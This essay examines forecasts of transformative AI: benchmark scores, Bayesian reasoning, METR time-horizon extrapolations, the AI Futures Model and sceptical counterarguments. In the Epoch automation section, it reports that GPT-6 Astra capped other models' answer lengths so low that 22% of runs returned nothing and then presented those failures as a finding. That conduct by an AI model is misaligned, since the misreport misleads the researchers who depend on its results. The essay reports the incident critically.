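# Intuitive leaps and demonstrated facts in forecasts of transformative AI

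## What a forecast of an unbuilt technology rests on

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody has built it, but forecasters publish estimates of when it will arrive, how quickly it would remake the economy, and how likely it would be to end in disaster. These estimates differ widely, even among people who follow the field closely and read the same research.

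In the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, recorded in November, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil together. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected superintelligence, meaning AI that does practically everything better than people do, in 2027. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. Both could draw on the same public evidence. These dates are for different events, so the thirteen years between them are a poor measure of how much the two disagree. Both also estimated the probability that AI research will speed itself up so much that AI passes every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Their views were already far apart in a November 2023 dialogue, which Erdil recalled in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI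 timelines*.

The practice of measuring transformative AI against the Industrial Revolution goes back at least to Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky was writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted a term for the kind of AI that mattered most to its planning. The term is defined by effects, whereas "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" describe what a system can do, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out. A very capable system that nobody has yet used would not count as transformative. Some studies instead count AI as transformative once the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year, about five times its usual rate.

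Every forecast of transformative AI contains both demonstrated facts and intuitive leaps, and it is often hard to tell them apart. A demonstrated fact is something people have observed and others can check, such as a test result or a measured growth rate. An intuitive leap is a step from demonstrated facts to a claim about something unobserved, based on judgment rather than a tested rule.

### Where observation ends

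Scores on one test, for example, rose steeply during 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced puzzle games in which the player sees a coloured grid and, without instructions, has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The foundation kept only games that at least two of ten ordinary people could finish on first sight. When it released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In September, a new OpenAI model scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

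These are demonstrated facts, but they need careful reading. The score measures efficiency rather than games won. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a fairly typical successful human needed by the number the model needed and squares the result, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25% for the level. The score also depends on the software around the model. The same GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next, and its successor has since reached 100% with an adapter, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect on an earlier model in July. Anyone quoting a score therefore needs to name both the model and its set-up.

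Anything beyond those games is inference. To get from the score to transformative AI, a forecaster must assume that skill at unfamiliar puzzles carries over to unfamiliar problems in general, that this broader skill carries over to paid work, that AI which can do paid work can also do AI research, and that all this would show up in the economy at large. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for AI, doubted the first of these assumptions. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result impressive but no proof of general intelligence, and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

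People can test some of these steps, and a tested step is no longer a leap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the regular work of their research group, Epoch AI, and graded the output as they would a colleague's. GPT-6 Astra and its closest rival each met 65% of the requirements on average, and the group would have sent back or discarded the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as a finding about those models. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models, including newer versions of both leaders, and none met the group's standard for employees.

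In the autumn of 2026, then, the puzzle score was well ahead of performance at this kind of work. That does not settle what happens next, because measures of real work are rising too. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of real freelance projects that AI completes at a quality a paying client would accept. The best system completed 2.5% when the test came out, and the best one in 2026 completed 15.8%. A forecaster who extrapolates this trend until AI completes most freelance work is also making a leap, but a smaller one than from puzzle scores, because the forecast is about the same quantity that was measured.

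Forecasters who make an intuitive leap often know exactly where they make it. The AI Futures Project previously used time horizons to estimate when programming would be automated. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that it completes at a stated success rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed "huge weaknesses" in their own method. One was that nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need before a company could do without its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

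Expecting things to go on much as before is also an inference from past cases to a future one, though it can look like the cautious default. The foundation's first test in the series lasted from 2019 to 2024. Someone who saw the scores of March 2026 and expected the third test to last about as long would have been reasoning sensibly from precedent, but would have been wrong within six months. The forecast also depends on how much of the past it extends. World economic growth has stayed at a few per cent a year for decades, and extending that trend gives more of the same. Over a much longer stretch of history, however, growth sped up. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, a summary of forecasting research from around 2021, cites one projection of this longer trend that implies growth above 30% a year starting at some point between 2043 and 2065.

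### Degrees of belief

Forecasters usually express how far they trust the leap in a forecast as a probability. This probability is a degree of belief. It cannot be a frequency, as it is with dice, because the year 2029 will happen only once. Someone who gives an event a 20% probability should be equally willing to take either side of a bet that stakes one dollar on the event against four dollars on its absence. A median date is the year by which the forecaster's probability reaches 50%. It need not be the most likely single year, and it can easily be later if the forecast has a long tail of possible late dates. Many readers of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of AI overtaking human researchers, took the title for a median. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

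Bayes' rule describes how a degree of belief should change when evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 20% becomes 1:4, one chance for against four chances against:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how likely a person thought a claim was before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds express how likely that person should think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

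*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses a medical example in which one patient is sick for every four who are healthy. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the initial odds of 1:4 by 3 gives 3:4, so a patient who tests positive has a 3/7 probability of being sick, or about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 who are sick and 24 of the 80 who are healthy test positive, so 18 of the 42 patients who test positive are sick.

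Suppose another doctor thinks the disease is much rarer and starts from odds of 1:99. The same result raises this doctor's odds to 3:99, or a probability of about 3%. The two doctors agree completely about the test, but their odds that the patient has the disease still differ by a factor of about 25, as they did before the result. It would take several more positive results to bring their probabilities close together, by pushing both towards certainty.

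The doctors' figures of 90% and 30% come from testing patients whose condition was already known. AI forecasters have no comparable collection of worlds, some on the verge of transformative AI and some decades away from it, in which to count how often puzzle scores jump. They have to judge the likelihood ratio as well as the prior, so both inputs depend on an intuitive leap. The arithmetic still helps measure the size of a disagreement. Erdil's 20% is odds of 1:4, the same as the patient's, and Kokotajlo's figure is somewhat better than 1:1. One piece of evidence that both men judged four times more likely in a world heading for runaway progress would bring Erdil to even odds, roughly where Kokotajlo started.

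### Where priors come from, and how forecasts end

A couple planning a new kitchen can estimate how long it will take by adding up the time for the plumbing, the wiring and the tiling. This is the inside view, a forecast from the details of the case. They can also ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. This is the outside view, a forecast from how similar cases turned out. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison.

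Karnofsky's summary includes two forecasts of transformative AI made in different ways. One study estimated how much computation it would take to train a model the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody would be able to afford it. It gave a probability of about 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100. Another deliberately ignored nearly all such detail and considered only how long people had been trying to build transformative AI, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not succeeded. Its central estimates were 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky considered both and estimated about 50% by 2060.

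The outside view depends on which reference class the forecaster chooses, and for AI that choice can largely determine the conclusion, so the method may be less disciplined than it sounds. Bankless' *AI DEBATE*, a 2025 podcast, set Kokotajlo against the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and framed the dispute as whether AI is like a new species or like electricity and the internet. Electricity took decades to change how factories worked, so a forecaster who compares AI to it has largely answered the question of speed before looking at any test scores.

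When two people disagree, it helps to look for a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger one. Erdil named one in the conversation with Kokotajlo: whether AI systems could go on improving AI research by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips. A forecast is also of limited use without a resolution, the point at which people can judge it right or wrong by an agreed rule. The rule for ARC-AGI-3, written in advance, is that an AI beats the test when it matches or exceeds human efficiency, averaged over all the private games, the first time it sees them. People can still argue over which set-up counts, and the choice can mean a score of 62.7% or 99.9%. "AI will transform the world" has no such rule, and the 15% growth figure is attractive because it supplies one.

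### Four questions in one

Much talk about "when AI arrives" combines four separate questions: whether a given capability is possible, when somebody will build it, how fast its effects will follow, and how dangerous it will be. A forecast of "two years" also means little unless the forecaster specifies the event. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events a forecaster might mean, from the development of a particular system, through its first impact on the physical world, to the death of every human being.

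The claim that the technology is possible is the weakest of these, since someone can accept that machines could one day do all human work and still expect it to take centuries. To predict when, careful forecasters name a specific capability. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers, if it had to lose one or the other. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. They expect SAR in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

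A good argument about one of the four questions can leave the others unresolved. Even an accurate date for TED-AI would not settle how quickly its effects would follow. Open Philanthropy has pointed out that by 1810 the Industrial Revolution's eventual impact may have been all but guaranteed, although most of it had yet to happen. Danger is a separate question. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control unless AI companies slow down substantially. Narayanan agrees that AI is powerful but expects it to stay controllable and to reshape society slowly, so the two disagree mainly about speed and danger.

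There are broadly three positions on how to forecast AI systems that nobody has built. Kokotajlo and others hold that visible trends and mechanisms are good enough grounds for a forecast, and that waiting for proof would leave too little time to act on it. Those who prefer to stay close to demonstrated facts reply that any untested step may fail, and that a long chain of such steps deserves little weight until somebody has tested them. Others doubt that either method can support a precise probability, because there is no record of comparable cases to check it against.

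## The case for reasoning ahead of demonstration

People who reason ahead to AI that nobody has built usually start from the point that some preparations take years. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that data support only some of their forecasting model's inputs and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". They publish it anyway because they expect that extending trends and modelling what drives them will leave people better prepared than waiting would. Karnofsky had a similar problem at Open Philanthropy, which had to plan its grants long before anyone could check a forecast.

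People can hold this view without expecting transformative AI to arrive soon or suddenly. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AI will remake the world fairly gradually, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has doubted that anyone can predict the date. All three let arguments with untested steps affect what they think people should do now.

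### Trends, mechanisms and analogies

The simplest leap is to extend a trend. The AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' yearly revenue was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group called this extrapolation a bit silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but gave it some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work. Its rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

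A mechanism explains why a trend should continue, which the trend alone does not, and it can also give a reason to expect the trend to change. The most important mechanism here is AI that speeds up AI research. Better AI does more of the research, the research produces better AI, and each round may take less time than the one before.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, defended a version based on how AI learns. Models have improved fastest at work a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Patel argued that AI research also has many checkable measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. AI could therefore become good at AI research while it is still worse than people at most other jobs. The gains would then spread, because learning methods tend to work on problems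 other than the ones they were developed for. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, for example. Patel expects AI systems that can do AI research to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

Cindy Wu objected on X that somebody must first define a measure that a model cannot game, and that this is most of the work. Patel pointed to existing measures. He also cited a study he had helped fund, which found that better training data explained more than better model designs did of the progress in the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026. The data had improved mainly through filtering and artificial text, which AI researchers work on without expert knowledge of any other field.

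One recent result favours Wu. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation is very close to the task Wu had in mind.

There is also some evidence that the loop has started. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

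Analogy is the boldest leap of the three, and forecasters use it mainly to judge how dangerous AI could be. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do with their forests. People have wiped out many species without wishing to harm them, usually because they wanted the land. The argument is that if AI came to outthink people as people outthink gorillas, human survival would depend on what the AI wanted.

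The analogy with gorillas and humans shows that superior intelligence can give one species power over another that is physically stronger. But it is a single case, and it differs from AI in an important respect, because gorillas did not design humans, test them, or decide which ones to keep. The analogy leaves open whether designers can control what they build, and it doesn't indicate when transformative AI might arrive.

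### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, made the best-known case against waiting for proof. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do almost everything people can. The argument has four premises:

1. People find it hard to act on a danger unless each of them knows that the others see it too.
2. A sign gives them that knowledge only if nearly everyone agrees on what it means.
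3. Until AGI exists, people will be able to dispute every sign of it.
4. The work of making AGI safe has to begin well before AGI exists.

It follows that people who wait for an agreed sign will begin too late.

The first two premises explain the title. Visible smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm. People act on an alarm because they know everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky drew on a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted. Students on their own responded 75% of the time, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

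Most of the essay defends the third premise. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that if people at the centre of a project can be this wrong, experts outside it will do worse, because a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know. Experts also tend to judge difficulty by the tools they have. Yudkowsky estimated, partly from an informal Twitter poll, that one graduate student could do in a week whatever the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

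People can also dispute what an AI's success at a task shows. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but mostly that chess takes less general ability than they had thought. Anyone can discount a later achievement in the same way. Yudkowsky noted that nobody has watched a thousand Earths develop AI and counted how often a given sign came ten years before AGI.

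The fourth premise rests on a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once, and anyone who wanted to wait should have to give the others a schedule of what to do and when.

The third premise has held up well so far. People have proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was close. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that AI has now managed all of them without most people concluding that AGI was close. More recently, METR's November estimate for Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward, while other writers took figures that OpenAI and Google published that autumn as evidence that such forecasts were badly wrong.

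The historical cases are weaker support than they look because Yudkowsky chose technologies that arrived. A fair test would also count those that experts correctly called distant. A commenter in MetaFilter's 2017 discussion of the essay complained that AI had the opposite record, since people had been predicting it within ten years since before the commenter was born. Yudkowsky had partly conceded this, accepting that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. He claimed only that the forecast feels the same to the person making it whether the technology is fifty years away or two. This makes an expert's sense that AGI is distant poor evidence that it is, without giving any reason to think AGI is near.

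A better reply disputes the claim that, without an agreed sign, action will come too late. The lone students in the smoke experiment needed no alarm. A government, a company or a single researcher can act on evidence that most people still reject, and many have done so. Agreement matters most where many parties must act together, as in an international halt to AI development. How late is too late also depends on how fast AI advances. If Christiano is right about gradual change, weaker AI will disrupt parts of the economy years before AGI, and people who dispute the test scores will still feel its effects. The argument is therefore stronger as a case against waiting for everyone to agree before starting cheap, slow preparations than as a case for any particular drastic step.

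It is also hard to reconcile with much of the forecasting done by people who accept it. Yudkowsky wrote that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. The AI Futures Project publishes median dates, which for most of its history have been further away than that.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

Those dates depend heavily on time horizons, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). METR pays skilled people to attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time. The 80% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. A three-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion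 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the human times better reflect how long a new hire would take than how long someone who already knows the project would.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) finds that the 50% horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Trends in the 80% horizon are very similar. The newest measurements are the least certain, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

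Suppose that the best AI in April 2026 had an 80% horizon of three hours, and that AI could replace a company's programmers once the horizon reached one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(2,000 ÷ 3) ≈ 9.4

At four months per doubling, that takes 37.5 months and ends in mid-2029. At seven months, METR's original figure, it takes almost five and a half years and ends in late 2031. METR's newer doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days give end dates of mid-2028, mid-2029 and spring 2031.

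All of these dates assume a constant doubling time. The AI Futures Project prefers a trend that itself speeds up, on the grounds that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. No constant doubling time ever gets it there. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes b times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

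T × (1 − bⁿ) ÷ (1 − b)

If T is four months and b is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the horizon reaches one working year in May 2028, about a year sooner than on the constant trend. Infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total, so AI would pass every finite horizon by August 2029, less than three months after the constant trend reaches one working year.

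The data do not show which curve is right. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than one common kind of accelerating curve. The faster growth since 2024 may be the start of an acceleration, but Kokotajlo thought it more likely that the growth came from companies spending far more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and that they could not keep raising that spending so fast. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, the one-year horizon would be delayed until early 2031.

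The forecast also depends on the target. Kokotajlo has asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough to automate coding, or whether it would take a horizon of a hundred years. The table shows when the horizon would reach different targets, starting from three hours in April 2026.

| Target (working time) | 4 months per doubling | 7 months per doubling | 4 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter |
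|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (80 hours) | late 2027 | early 2029 | mid-2027 |
| One month (167 hours) | early 2028 | late 2029 | late 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | mid-2029 | late 2031 | mid-2028 |
| A hundred years (200,000 hours) | mid-2031 | mid-2035 | early 2029 |

We can't yet tell by measurement which row is right, because nobody has measured the horizon of an AI that replaced a company's programmers. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a reason to think a low target might be enough. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split among several people, but a year-long project is usually many shorter jobs with some coordination between them. AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then handle a project of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, thought this probably would not work completely, since dividing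 up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

Kokotajlo's target shows how much room there is for judgment. He lowered it from three years to one in early 2026 because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his estimated rate.

Errors in the starting point have a modest effect on a forecast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift a forecast by about five months if horizons double every four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10%. METR may also have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, an untested source of bias that could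 change the doubling time itself.

Data from inside AI companies pose a more serious challenge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with OpenAI and Google data on how AI does at their employees' own tasks. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so correcting for it would delay every date in the four-month column by 20 months. That delay alone would leave the case for transformative AI within a decade or so intact. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If AI is improving more slowly at real work than on the benchmark, the gap will keep widening, and a one-off correction won't fix the forecast.

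### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

The AI Futures Model begins with the same kind of extrapolation and adds what a straight line leaves out. It has three stages.

The opening stage ends when AI can do all of an AI company's coding. The model adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, and for the help AI already gives those researchers. Since August 2026 the forecasters have also had the option of extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, instead of time horizons. Lifland and colleagues assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift for full automation of coding at 20x. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

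The target is easier to define for uplift than for time horizons, but the starting point is harder to measure. METR found uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x in one study and warned that these figures were probably too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated 4x in an internal survey. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a current uplift of 1.2x gives a forecast of May 2029, and 4x gives September 2027.

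In the middle stage, AI catches up with the best human researchers at what the group calls research taste, which is the ability to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. Automated coding lets a company run experiments sooner, but computing power limits how many it can run, so the choice of experiment becomes increasingly important. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). How long the stage lasts depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes fully automatic, and on how fast it then improves. METR's failed attempt to get useful evaluations out of AI models is directly relevant because deciding what to measure is part of research taste.

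After SAR, AI does the research that improves AI, and the model covers this feedback loop through top-expert-dominating AI to superintelligence. Better research taste produces better AI, which has better taste, but good ideas also become harder to find. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger, and the formula for a changing doubling time shows how large the difference can be. Suppose AI's contribution to the speed of research takes six months to double the first time. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take 19 months. If each takes 20% longer, ten doublings take 13 years.

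In the December 2025 version, with Lifland's median inputs, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before when only research taste improved. In 38% of the simulations the doublings became shorter, and in 17% they shortened at least as sharply as in the 70% example. Extra computing power can speed up progress even when better taste alone would not. The simulations ranged from a leap to superintelligence within months of SAR to a loop that stalled until companies had more chips, so Erdil's crux about a fixed stock of chips is relevant here.

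The inputs become less firmly grounded from one stage to the next:

| Input | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Time horizons so far | Measured, with wide error margins for the newest models |
| Current doubling time | Judged from measurements: 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland in early 2026 |
| Constant or accelerating trend | Judged, mostly on theoretical grounds |
| Time horizon or uplift needed to automate coding | Judged |
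| Current coding uplift | Judged from one study, staff surveys and other researchers' estimates |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Inferred from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures |
| How research skill carries over to other work | A very rough conversion, by the group's own description |

Forecasters who share the model can therefore still disagree widely. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They differed far more on how late it might come. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

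The structure of the model can matter as much as its inputs. When the group replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later. Changes in the modelling explained more of this shift than new data did. The earlier model did not account for software research getting harder as it goes on. It also included researchers' labour as the only input, leaving out the computing power that experiments need. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding.

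Kokotajlo drew a similar lesson about the feedback loop. He trusted the model less on the loop than on the date of automated coding, and thought how to model the loop was a bigger question than the value of any one input. He also expected little new evidence on it during 2026.

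## The case for staying close to what has been shown

Many people who follow the field closely think forecasts should rely very little on AI speeding up its own research until we have seen more of it happen. They include Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, many growth economists, and many superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought explosive economic growth very unlikely.

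### Agreement about direction

Hardly any of the people who make this case think AI is a minor technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that gave the position its name, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" too. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. A few months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they had to explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan has since compared AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution. By the usual definition, he therefore expects transformative AI, but he thinks the transformation will take decades.

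In their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say the pace of change will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on how fast AI improves. They also announce a research organisation that will collect evidence on this and on whether AI can speed up its own development.

The philosopher Dan Williams calls a similar position "responsible AI scepticism". In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) attributes three claims to the other side: that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. Each claim includes a direction, a speed and a scale, and Williams doubts the speed and the scale. A responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss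 today's systems as fancy autocomplete, predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy.

Williams concedes that he knows of no decisive argument for scepticism. Sceptics therefore have to allow that the "crazy" people (he uses the word affectionately) might be right, and societies should give that possibility heavy weight when deciding what to do. He also concedes that the best sceptical arguments show at most that AI will improve more slowly and unevenly than the other side expects, and that its effects will take longer to arrive. Someone persuaded by all of these arguments would still have reason to prepare for very capable AI, but would have more time to do it.

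### How rarely the world changes fast

Williams begins with what people should expect before looking at any evidence about AI. Extreme events are rare, and the other side predicts the largest and fastest change in human history within a few years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, a period in which electricity, cars and computers all arrived.

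The world economy has not grown by 15% in any year on record. Laplace's rule is one crude way to turn such a record into a probability. If something has not happened in n years, the rule gives the chance that it will happen within the next m years as

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

With 150 years of records, the chance of a year of explosive growth in the next ten is 10/161, or about 6%, which is odds of roughly 1:15. To reach even odds, a forecaster who starts there needs evidence about 15 times more probable if explosive growth is coming than if it is not. Impressive test scores may not be enough, because sceptics would expect many of the same scores even if AI spreads slowly.

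The 6% is sensitive to the choice of period, and counting only the years from 1950 to 2025 raises it to 11%. The rule also treats every year as a repeat of the same trial. People who expect an explosion reject that assumption because no earlier year had machines that could do research. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* reports that many economists still consider the steady post-war trend the safest one to extend, though they accept that ignoring earlier centuries makes any forecast less certain.

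Default scepticism works better for the economy than for AI's abilities. World output has a long and steady record, whereas AI has often gone from failing a test to passing it within a year or two. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved that score in July 2025.

### Chains of uncertain steps

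Another argument for caution is that a forecast built from many steps needs all of them to hold. Consider one route from today's AI to explosive growth. Time horizons keep growing until AI can do all of a company's coding. AI then acquires good research taste. AI research speeds itself up despite a limited supply of chips. The resulting skills carry over to most other work, companies and governments put AI to that work, and the world economy grows by more than 15% a year as a result. Someone who gives each of these six steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole chain a probability of

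0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

If a conclusion depends on six steps, each with a probability of 80% given the earlier ones, it has a 26% chance of being true, so it is probably false even though every step is likely. For the conclusion to be more likely than not, each step would need a probability of just over 89%. Somebody who holds this view should raise their estimate as steps are demonstrated. If researchers demonstrate one step, its probability rises to nearly 100% and the conclusion's rises from 26% to 33%. A second demonstration raises it to 41% and a third to 51%.

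Critics of the argument accept the multiplication but doubt that people put the right numbers into it. Each 80% should be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened, but people tend to judge each step on its own. This can make the result wrong because steps often succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an 80% chance that current methods are powerful enough to make every step 95% likely, and a 20% chance that they are so limited that each step is only 20% likely. Judged on its own, each step has an 80% chance (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2). The chance of all six is 59%, more than twice the 26% found by multiplying 80% across the six steps.

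There may also be several routes to the same end. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* breaks the argument that AI threatens human survival into a series of steps. The step from badly motivated AI systems to a loss of human control requires only "at least one of" several claims to be true. If three independent routes each have a 26% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 60%. But anyone who defends the chain of steps by appealing to correlation has to accept that the routes may be correlated too. Routes that depend on the same chips and methods will tend to fail together, so three may be little better than one.

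Dividing a claim into more steps can also make a forecast too low, a mistake Yudkowsky has called the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to write down probabilities close to 100%, so each extra step lowers the result whether or not it adds any real doubt. Six steps that each deserve 97% give 83%, but a cautious forecaster who writes 90% for each gets 53%. If the forecaster then splits each step in two and writes 90% twelve times, the result is 28% for the same claim. The same method can make a forecast too high just as easily. Someone could list six routes to transformative AI, give each an 80% chance of failing, and conclude that the chance of all six failing is only 26%.

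The total therefore means little unless the forecaster has thought about how the steps depend on each other and what other routes exist. The argument is more useful for finding the weakest step, and it counts most against detailed scenarios that require many specific events by a specific date.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan expects the economic effects of AI to take decades, even if researchers succeed at every technical step. His July keynote, in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), divides the process into four stages. First, companies improve their models. They then turn the models into products, such as coding agents. Early users find out by trial what the products are good for. Finally, organisations rebuild their work around the technology. This last stage is by far the slowest, and Narayanan thinks it has not really started even in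 software, where people adopted AI early.

Narayanan compares AI to electricity. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity could deliver power anywhere in the building, so the layout could follow the assembly line. Factories then also needed different training and hiring practices and new labour laws. Narayanan expects companies that use AI as a "drop-in" replacement for workers to make the same mistake as those factory owners.

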